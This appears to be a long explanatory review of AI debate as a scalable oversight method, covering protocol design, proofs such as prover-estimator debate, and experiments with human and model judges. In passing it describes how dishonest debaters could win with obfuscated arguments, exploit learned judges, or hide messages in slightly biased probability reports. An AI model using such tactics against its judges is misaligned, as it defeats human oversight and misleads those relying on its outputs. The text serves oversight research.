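In theory, more turns let a debate settle harder problems. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the opinion still swings back and forth at the end, the debate was too short. In 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that the number of turns had little effect on the judge's accuracy, although their models had not been trained to debate.

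The judge can also take part. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge could ask questions between turns and share their current beliefs with the debaters. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the earlier study attributed its success partly to these questions and partly to letting the judge decide when to end the debate.

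*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives an example of what can go wrong when judges can't ask questions. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, a judge without expertise misunderstood the question being debated and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. But letting judges ask questions can also expose a human liar who hesitates before answering, and an AI might not hesitate. In their next attempt, the organisers let one judge ask questions and then showed the finished transcript to other judges.

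The last speaker has an advantage because nobody can reply. In the MNIST games with commitment and six pixels, the honest player won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Carro and colleagues found a significant bias towards the second speaker when debaters spoke in turn. A judge can also favour a debater because of where their arguments appear in the transcript. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o's verdicts depended partly on whether the correct debater spoke first.

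One remedy is for both debaters to write their statements for each round at the same time, which also lets the researchers show the statements to the judge in either order. But neither debater can then answer the other until the next round, and Irving and colleagues expect this game to be noisier and harder to learn. They also suggest giving one side a handicap, or holding the debate a second time with the roles reversed, which doubles the judge's reading. In a game with one proposer and one critic, the designer can let the proposer answer the criticism, but then the critic cannot correct a misleading answer.

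Short statements save the judge's time and make manipulation harder. Irving and colleagues think one short sentence is unlikely to talk a person into something dangerous, so the opponent has a chance to warn the judge before the attempt succeeds. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words because their judge favoured long criticisms, and they reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

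### Why one debater's gain is the other's loss

Irving and colleagues keep the debaters in competition because rewarding both when both are honest would require a way to recognise honesty, which the judge lacks. If both debaters could win, they could also agree on the same lie and both be rewarded. Irving and colleagues do concede that training models to be as convincing as possible sounds like training them to deceive.

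Neither debater should be able to gain unless the other loses, but their rewards do not have to add up to zero. In the 2026 experiments, the rewards added up to one, which gives the same equilibria. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, debate did no better than training without a critic.

Scoring a debate only as a win or a loss can encourage a debater who is behind to gamble. A Go player who is behind may start a risky fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. Similarly, a debater may try an obscure but true argument, or a lie. Irving and colleagues suggest that a graded score could discourage this, because a gamble that usually worsens the debater's position would lower their average score. The averaged verdicts in the 2026 experiments were a kind of graded score.

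Designers can also choose how much the debaters know about each other. Irving and colleagues proposed giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. The opponent could then easily discover a deliberate lie, but would still have to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues instead let each debater reason privately and showed its opponent and the judge only the final text.

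### Reward models as judges of debates

If the debaters state their answers and say nothing more, the judge chooses between two outputs, as in RLHF. A debate adds arguments before that choice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) therefore describes debate as another way of labelling rewards.

The rest of the RLHF procedure can stay the same. A reward model learns from people's verdicts on a sample of debates, then judges most of the others. Irving and colleagues argue that the reward model should need less training data than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers can test the reward model by having people judge the same debates and comparing the verdicts.

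A learned judge also makes overoptimisation a problem again, because debaters can find statements that it scores too highly. The opponent may object, but that helps only if the judge gives the objection enough weight. People would therefore need to keep judging recent debates during training, as they did with clips of Pong.

As in RLAIF, the judge can also be an ordinary language model. This saves even more human time, but a model may respond to arguments differently from a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference in its title.

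## When honest debaters can be expected to win

Suppose a proposer defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, and the answer follows only if every step is true. One step is false. The critic knows from other evidence that the answer is wrong, but neither debater can tell which step is at fault. The critic can dispute only one step, so it picks the false one in an average of one debate per thousand. In the other 999, the judge examines a true step and the proposer wins, so training rewards the false answer almost every time.

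The judge can't solve this by believing any critic who insists there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could make the same complaint about a correct argument of 1,000 steps. The two debates would look almost identical, since nearly every step the judge could check would be true.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people about physics questions. They had found remedies for several other tricks. For example, if a debater used a vague word and later chose whichever meaning suited him, his opponent could question one of the debater's teammates who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. But they found no remedy for obfuscated arguments.

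A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. Suppose he has to defend a false claim, F. He picks a statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that if A is true then F is true. Together these two claims imply F. Because F is false, exactly one of them is false, but nobody can tell which without finding out whether A is true. He can then split each claim in two by a similar method. After ten rounds of splitting he has 1,024 claims, and any of them is equally likely to be the false one.

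As another example, a computer can quickly show that a large number has factors without finding any of them. A liar can still claim that the number has no factors below some point and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater can explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little.

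The physics debates had no such giveaway. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the questions they were studying, and honest arguments were long too. They had written out less than half of one honest argument, and it already contained around 30 claims. This evidence comes from a small group, and according to a comment on the post, nobody had systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

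Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if checking steps at random would expose a flaw. Random checks can do this when the argument has few steps, or when the conclusion could be false only if many steps were false. They doubted that arguments of either kind could justify many important decisions. An expert may be right to feel 90% sure of something without being able to lay out a case that a layperson could check step by step.

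### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem with cross-examination. The proposer writes out every step in a form a person could check, and the judge checks only the disputed step. The critic no longer has to guess, because it can go through all the steps and predict what a person would say about each.

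An honest debater can provably win this game with little more computing than it would take to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The amount of human judgement needed does not grow with the length of the argument, so a rater could give feedback on a long legal contract after reading a fixed number of sentences.

The proof also covers questions that people answer differently. Suppose a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. The proposer estimates that 75% of people would agree about the flaw. If the critic objects, human raters examine that one study, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. When judgements vary like this, the proof guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, so the debate has to be repeated.

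This version needs a further assumption, because small errors in many estimates can add up. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by no more than *K* points. An answer that depends on all of 1,000 judgements can have a *K* of 1,000. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of *K*. Even when *K* is 1, the published protocol, taken literally, needs about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though a practical version could probably use far fewer.

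The main drawback is that the debaters have to write and read the whole argument. In the debate about prime numbers, by contrast, 40 halvings could settle a dispute about a trillion numbers because the proposer never wrote out the full count. Barnes and Christiano had pointed out that a model trained to imitate a human checker could check every step without any debate, given enough computing power.

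### Putting a probability on each part

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to splitting claims into parts but gave the critic an easier job. The proposer, called the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The critic, called the estimator, states how likely each of these is to be true. The prover then chooses one for further debate and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. The prover earns more the further the estimate was from the truth, but loses if it named the wrong direction. It can also earn rewards along the way if the estimator's probabilities contradict one another.

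For example, the 1,000 steps can be arranged as ten parts, each with ten smaller parts of ten steps. The estimator gives the conclusion a zero probability of being true but has no information about where the flaw is, so it assigns a 10% chance of error to each part, 1% to each smaller part and 0.1% to each step. These numbers are consistent, so the prover can't profit from a contradiction. At the last level, the prover can claim that some step is more than 99.9% likely to be true. It gains 0.001 if the step is true and loses 0.999 if it is false. One step in 1,000 is false, so its average gain is zero.

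Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any prover strategy, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward close to the reward from its correct answers. This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but only by a limited factor. An honest prover can secure a minimum reward against any estimator if it has a suitable argument. Therefore, at equilibrium, the prover answers almost all questions correctly.

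The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then adapts to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the prover could still win with a wrong answer to a particular question.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to find it. The procedure that constructs the estimator requires the correct answers, which nobody would have in real training. Each split must also have few parts, because every additional part multiplies the bound on the amount of computation by at least eight.

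### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

A dishonest estimator can use the same vague doubts against a true argument. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true, but the estimator gives the same probabilities as before. Each step's probability is off by only 0.1%, so the honest prover gains 0.001 at the end. Detecting such a small advantage over a liar takes about as many debates as finding the flaw by checking steps at random.

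Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for honest provers whose arguments are *stable*. Let ε be the largest probability that any single part of an argument is wrong. The argument is stable with constant ρ if the probability that its conclusion changes is never more than ρ × ε. A small ρ means that a few mistakes are unlikely to overturn the conclusion.

| Claimed support for the conclusion | Fewest parts that must be wrong to overturn it | ρ |
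|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 15 of the 60 | 4 |
| All ten steps hold, and all are needed | 1 of the 10 | 10 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| All 1,000 steps hold, and all are needed | 1 of the 1,000 | 1,000 |

An honest prover needs to find only one stable argument for its answer. If it can't, a true answer may lose, which makes debate less useful, but a false answer still gains nothing on average, so debate is no less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that this failure may matter most in mathematics, where one wrong step ruins a proof, and that software could check those steps instead. Debate could then handle claims based on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

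The original definition of stability contained an error that undermined the main theorem. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed it. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability that each part is wrong, instead of probabilities that depend on the other parts.

### Checking parts at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) handles the same class of problems without asking for probabilities. The proposer splits its claim into parts and states whether each is true. The critic works out ρ for that split, and the proposer loses immediately if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, the critic draws one part at random, giving more weight to parts that matter more, and the debate continues with that part.

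Suppose the proposer falsely claims that most of 90 papers support its conclusion, and lists 60 as supporting it. At least 15 of the 60 must be wrongly listed, so a paper picked at random from the list has at least a one in four chance of being one of them. If the debate goes through three levels of this kind, the chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1 in 64. About 190 debates would then give a 95% chance of exposing the false claim, although the full argument could contain 729,000 claims at the lowest level.

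The critic has to understand how the parts support the conclusion, but doesn't need to know which part is false. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. This is a stronger result than a Stackelberg equilibrium, and it holds for each question separately. The paper says this should make training more stable, but does not test it.

Debating fragile arguments still takes a lot of work. For a debate with *d* levels, the number of repetitions grows with ρ to the power *d*. The paper proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. If all 1,000 steps are necessary, the debaters and the judge must together consider something like 1,000 verdicts, including those that the debaters predict. Writing out the whole argument means a person has to give only one verdict, but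 the debaters must still do the rest of the work.

### Right verdicts that still steer the judge

All three protocols are designed to get the disputed question right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often choose among several accurate arguments that would win. It may use that choice to influence what the judge believes about something else. For example, a model could win the debate about caffeine honestly while choosing studies that also make one brand of drink look safe.

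Holland and colleagues analysed the 2023 protocol to measure this freedom. The proposer reports a probability at each step, and the judge accepts small inaccuracies. The proposer can therefore shift its reports slightly up or down to convey a hidden yes-or-no message with little risk to its chance of winning. The amount of information conveyed grows with the square of this bias and in proportion to the number of rounds, so a proposer that makes the bias ten times smaller needs roughly 100 times as many rounds to convey the same amount.

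This result is narrower than the concern about steering. It measures how much information the debate contains about the hidden message, whether or not the judge notices or understands it. Holland and colleagues do not prove that the judge ends up with a false belief. But the experiments on paltering suggested that true statements can mislead people, so a correct verdict does not establish that a debate was harmless.

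Holland and colleagues propose having the critic look for persistent bias over a series of rounds. This leaves less room for hidden messages but does not eliminate them, and it gives the judge more work. Barnes and Christiano had also let debaters object when an opponent's true claims created a misleading impression. Their rule concerned the question under debate, so it would not obviously help with an impression about a different subject.

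### Learning from many debates

A protocol can identify the right answer to one question without teaching a model to answer the next. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory mostly overlooked this. That theory assumed the debaters already knew how the judge would respond to any argument. In their model, the debaters start with a set of possible judges and must work out from the verdicts which one they face. They never see the correct answers, so a proposer that loses can't be sure whether its answer was wrong or it argued badly.

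Lechner and colleagues constructed cases in which competing debaters never learn to answer correctly, but cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperating critic raises objections to find out what is true, whereas a competing critic only wants the proposer to lose. The result doesn't show that cooperation would be better in practice, because it assumes both debaters already want to find the truth. Irving and colleagues made the debaters compete because they had no independent way to reward honesty.

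Wrong verdicts can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. Suppose the best learner would make ten mistakes in total with a perfect judge. If the judge then gives 100 wrong verdicts, there are cases in which every learner makes on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each question, 100 wrong labels would lead to little more than 100 mistakes over a long enough run. The result for debate describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict how much harm a typical judge's errors would do, but it means that a low error rate among judges cannot by itself guarantee a low error rate in the trained model.

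### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover-estimator game. They used QuALITY, the reading questions from the experiment by Wen and colleagues, and started both players from the same small, 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Stronger language models replaced the human judge in deciding whether claims were true. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match those verdicts in each of up to 100 rounds. Every five rounds, they updated the prover with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers.

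Neither player improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the errors in its probabilities kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model hardly changed. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters had similar problems. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it had the passage.

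Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that favour honesty at equilibrium may not lead to honesty in training. They call the failures structural instead of blaming small models, but they also say the results do not refute the theory. The second claim is easier to defend, because the players probably never came close to the equilibrium the theorem describes. The smallest prover was updated once every five rounds, only about 20 times in total, and its behaviour barely changed.

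The experiment also differed from the theoretical game because the estimator learned from verdicts on the intermediate claims as well as the final one. Real judges could not supply these verdicts if the claims were too hard for them. Debates were short, and Guan and Hou did not test whether the prover could hide a flaw. Their results are therefore evidence that small models struggle to split claims sensibly and estimate probabilities, but we can learn little from them about whether the protocol would stop a capable prover from using an obfuscated argument.

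### What the proofs assume about people

The proofs treat human verdicts on the simplest claims as the standard of truth. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allowed for random variation in these verdicts, but left open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some claims. Suppose people would reject ten of the 1,000 steps in a true argument. A dishonest critic that can predict their verdicts can point to one of those ten steps and win every time. An honest critic needs the same ability to predict human judgement in order to find real flaws.

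The physics debates give some evidence about how accurate people would have to be. For the honest debater to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Workers recruited online judged poorly at first, so the researchers accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly. The trials were not designed to measure how often people misjudge individual steps, so they cannot show whether any of the protocols would tolerate those errors.

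The proofs also assume that the chance of a given verdict depends only on the claim being judged and the information formally attached to it. A person who has just read a long debate may also be influenced by its framing, which is one of Holland and colleagues' concerns. A designer could reduce this influence by showing the final claim to someone who has not read the rest. But that person would need enough context to understand the claim, and the debaters would supply it.

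Stability also depends on people agreeing on how the parts support the conclusion. ρ is easy to calculate for an argument that relies on what a majority of papers found, but much harder for one that weighs a patient's comfort against her chance of recovery. None of these papers measures how many of the questions people want to debate have stable arguments, or how often a model could find one.

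## Whether debates make judges more accurate

The proofs describe what should happen when debaters play well and people judge small claims correctly. Experiments have mostly tested the simpler question of whether judges give more correct verdicts after reading a debate than without one. The debaters were people or off-the-shelf language models told to win, and nobody trained the models on the judge's verdicts. The results therefore measure the quality of the verdicts as a training signal, but not what a model would learn from them.

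A typical experiment uses questions with known answers and a judge who can't answer them reliably. Some judges lack information, such as the story a question is about. Others have all the information but lack the ability to use it, like a small model checking a larger model's program. The judge answers alone, after a debate, or after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. If there are two answers to choose from, guessing is right 50% of the time.

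If a one-sided adviser misleads judges badly enough, debate can make them more accurate than consultancy does but no more accurate than they would be with no help. An experiment therefore needs to compare debate with both consultancy and judges working alone.

### Consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their consultant had to defend the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half.

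Consultancy, in which a consultant argues for an assigned answer, is meant to represent RLHF at its worst. An early version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, compares a model trained with RLHF to an expert whom a non-expert pays for answers that look good. In the extreme case, the expert would argue equally well for any answer, as a consultant does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who questions a chatbot before accepting its answer is also in a kind of consultancy.

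Critics consider assigned consultancy too weak a baseline for debate. Suppose a gullible judge believes whatever a single adviser argues. If the experimenter assigns the adviser a wrong answer half the time, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the adviser is a model that gets 75% of the questions right and argues for its own answer, the same judge is right 75% of the time. Comparing debate with assigned consultancy therefore adds those 25 percentage points to debate's measured advantage.

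In 2024, Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal adopted it in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* because they considered a consultant artificially weak when it must defend an answer it would not endorse. A commenter on their post, evidently Julian Michael, agreed that open consultancy is more realistic in some ways but argued that oversight research should still test the adversarial case, where a model may be trying to mislead.

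Both have a point, because the two baselines measure different risks. Open consultancy tests how a judge copes with an ordinary model that makes honest mistakes, and assigned consultancy replaces that model with one that defends falsehoods as readily as truths. Assigned consultancy is still not strictly a worst case, because a policy trained by RLHF can learn which wrong answers its judge tends to believe, whereas an assigned consultant has to defend whichever wrong answer the experimenter picked.

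Neither version closely resembles ordinary RLHF, in which raters usually see two outputs and no argument about either. A comparison with a judge who sees only the output is more useful to a developer who already uses RLHF.

### Judges who cannot see the text

The earliest results were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave judges QuALITY questions and too little time to read the whole passage. Skilled human writers argued for each answer and pointed to key quotes. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, whether there was one round or two.

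Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges completely and again used skilled human debaters. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) reports that this time judges were significantly more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the mistakes in consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opposing debater would have had a reason to quote that evidence.

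The experiments differed in too many ways to show why the second one succeeded. Michael's judges had no access to the story, could ask questions, and could decide when to end the debate. They also began with no strong opinion about the answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* lists this as a limitation, along with the possibility that the best debating strategy on harder questions would be too complicated for a judge to follow.

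In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models that had read the story. They used both people and weaker models as judges:

| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 48% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 88% |

Both kinds of judge gained 28 points. Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, without using the correct answers, and the judges became even more accurate.

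The debaters could quote from the story, and the judge knew which quotes were genuine. That gave the judge evidence that no debater could fake, like the pixels in the MNIST experiment. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from judging it better. Finding evidence is useful when a document is too long for anyone to read. The result is weaker evidence that debate would help a judge who has read every line of a proof and still can't tell whether it is valid.

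### Judges who can see everything but lack the skill

Kenton and colleagues tested other kinds of gap by having weaker models judge debates on mathematics, coding, logic and questions that combine text with images, as well as on passages hidden from the judge. When debaters and consultants were assigned the answers they argued for, debate beat consultancy on every task. But debate beat the judge answering alone only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. On the other tasks the results were mixed, and debate sometimes lowered accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

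*Inference only debate experiments using math problems* found much the same on school mathematics. Debate did only slightly better than consultancy and often did worse than the judge alone. Although more persuasive debaters had made the judge more accurate with hidden stories, they did not do so with mathematics. Judges also tended to favour debaters from their own model family.

A plausible reason for this difference is that when the story is hidden from the judge, an honest debater can settle a dispute with one quote. If the judge can already see the whole problem, the debater can only add reasoning, and a judge who could reliably tell good reasoning from bad would need less help.

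Part of the problem may be that the judges were unprepared. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for models tuned to answer questions directly. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* recommends that debate experiments train the judge on exactly the quantity it is supposed to produce, which most of the experiments here did not do.

A more capable judge also helps. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), judges won more often on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, as their general ability rose, while the debaters' ability made little difference. The researchers consider this promising for specialised judges. But a more capable judge would probably also do better without a debate, so the trend doesn't measure how much the debate contributes.

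### Critics that can agree

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate does help a judge who can see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. A program could check every solution. They paired each debater with a weaker judge. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

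The proposer wrote a solution and defended it. A critic, played by the same model, read the solution and could agree or disagree. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

The researchers scored the judges with a measure called *macro-F1*, because a judge who approves everything can have a respectable accuracy if most solutions are right. It is the average of two scores:

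score on correct solutions = 2 × correct solutions accepted / (all solutions accepted + all correct solutions)

score on wrong solutions = 2 × wrong solutions rejected / (all solutions rejected + all wrong solutions)

Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts all of them is right 60% of the time, but has an F1 score of 0.75 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.375. Another judge accepts 50 of the correct solutions and 15 of the wrong ones. This judge is right 75% of the time and has F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.67, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.73.

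Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points (hundredths) compared with open consultancy on three of the five pairings. The 7-point figure comes from one pairing of Qwen models, whose gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. The changes on the other two pairings, +1.4 and −0.2 points, were not significant.

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three pairings on mathematics, and published scores for a judge who saw only the solution:

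| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Open consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
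| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On mathematics, whether debate helps depends on the baseline. With the gpt-oss models, debate beat consultancy by 6 points, but the judge did just as well with the solution alone. With the weakest pair, the judge did better alone than after a full debate. In every mathematics pairing, hearing the proposer defend its solution made the judge less accurate, because the judge agreed with the proposer too readily.

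Where debate helped in the original experiments, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted. That share fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. Reducing wrong acceptances is more valuable for training, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the policy for producing it. Debate's extra computing does not explain the improvement, at least on code, where adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate.

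Rebuttals made little difference on the three pairings where judges became more accurate. Judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. This result applies only to existing models labelling finished work. Rebuttals might still matter if training gave the critic a reason to mislead.

### What makes a critic useful

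Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only if the critic gives the judge a *usable advantage*. This means the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is with the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

Debate can fail to make judges more accurate even when checking solutions is easier than producing them. All the debater models were better at judging solutions than at producing them, but two of them did not improve their judges' accuracy. In those two pairings, the judge could already classify solutions about as well as the critic.

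The judges in those pairings also did their own checking less often when they had a critic to listen to. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict. The small gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the consultancies, compared with 16% to 31% of the debates. The successful judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the debates reviewed.

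The usable-advantage condition is only a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. They formulated it to explain the results of five pairings, and both parts of it failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether each part is necessary. The two parts also coincided with differences in general capability. The judge and critic always came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors.

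The successful judges also seem to have been less independent than their checking suggests. Their scores were within 3 points of the critic's. In the later post, the judge in the stronger Qwen pair had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it labelled correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, since critics make mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably rubber-stamping the critic much of the time. The high checking rates do not contradict this, because they cover only correct verdicts.

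A judge who follows a critic does well as long as the critic is honest. These critics could agree with a correct solution, so they had no reason to invent faults. For this reason a commenter, evidently Michael, called the method a "scaffolded grader". He also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate because consultancy makes judges say yes more often. The researchers answered this with *balanced accuracy*, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and on wrong ones, which is 50% for a judge that guesses, however often it says yes. On this measure, debate still led consultancy by 13 to 14 points on the three pairings that had gained in the original experiment. The results are good evidence that an honest, more capable critic improves a weak judge's labels, but the first objection stands because they don't test whether the judge could resist a dishonest critic.

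### People compared with model judges

Most of these experiments used models in place of human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, tested whether that matters. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life, nuclear fusion, and American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, over three rounds of up to 100 words per turn. The participants could not look anything up, and the debaters had no verified quotes.

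The central comparison involved 172 of the 507 people in the five experiments. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate or took part in one consultancy, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate, a significant improvement. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who spoke to a consultant.

The debate group happened to start below chance, so some of its gain might be a drift back towards 50%. Counting who changed their mind gives a better comparison. These figures follow from the percentages in the paper:

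| | Started wrong and ended right | Started right and ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

After the debate, people abandoned right answers less often than wrong ones, so guessing again at random doesn't explain the result. Debate corrected no larger a share of mistakes than consultancy did, but far fewer people abandoned right answers. Consultants who argued for a false statement had nobody to contradict them, and the people they spoke to still became more confident. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale in the consultancy group, compared with 58 to 68 after debate.

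An accuracy of 58% is still low for a training signal. Combining judges helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

The results for models were more varied than the paper's title suggests. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved in accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the change was not quite significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other large models showed no significant change.

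Unlike the people, these models already knew the correct answer about 80% of the time on average, so a debate could teach them little and had many chances to mislead them. Carro and colleagues tried to make the starting points more equal by instructing models to hold a true or false belief about each topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but did not significantly help the other three large models. The researchers also instructed the judges to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, which made it impossible to tell whether a model was weighing arguments or trying to follow two conflicting instructions.

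The study therefore doesn't show that people judge debates better than models do. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, neither people nor models could know the story, and both gained equally from debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that models given human personas judged contested public claims more accurately than people did.

The study does show that results from model judges can't simply be applied to people. Kenton and colleagues' disappointing results on mathematics and logic came entirely from models, so people might benefit either more or less than the models did from the same debates. This doesn't matter for RLAIF, where the judge is a model. But the developer should test the particular model being used, since the accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved in opposite directions on the same material.

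### The pattern across the experiments

| Study | Judge | What the judge lacked | Comparison | Result for debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | People | Time to read the passage | No arguments | No gain |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | The passage | Assigned consultancy | Significantly more accurate |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People | The passage | Judge alone | 60% → 88% |
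| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Models | The passage | Judge alone | 48% → 76% |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Models | The passage | Judge alone | More accurate |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Models | Ability | Judge alone | Mixed |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Models | The passage or ability | Assigned consultancy | More accurate on every task |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Models | Ability | Open consultancy | Gain of 7 to 16 points in macro-F1 on three pairings, none on two |
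| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | People | Knowledge of the topic | Their own earlier answers | 41% → 58%, with no gain from assigned consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Models | Often nothing | Their own earlier answers | Mixed |

Judges are usually more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy, whatever knowledge or ability they lack. Much of that advantage comes from consultancy's poor results, so it is weak evidence that debate would improve on RLHF as developers practise it.

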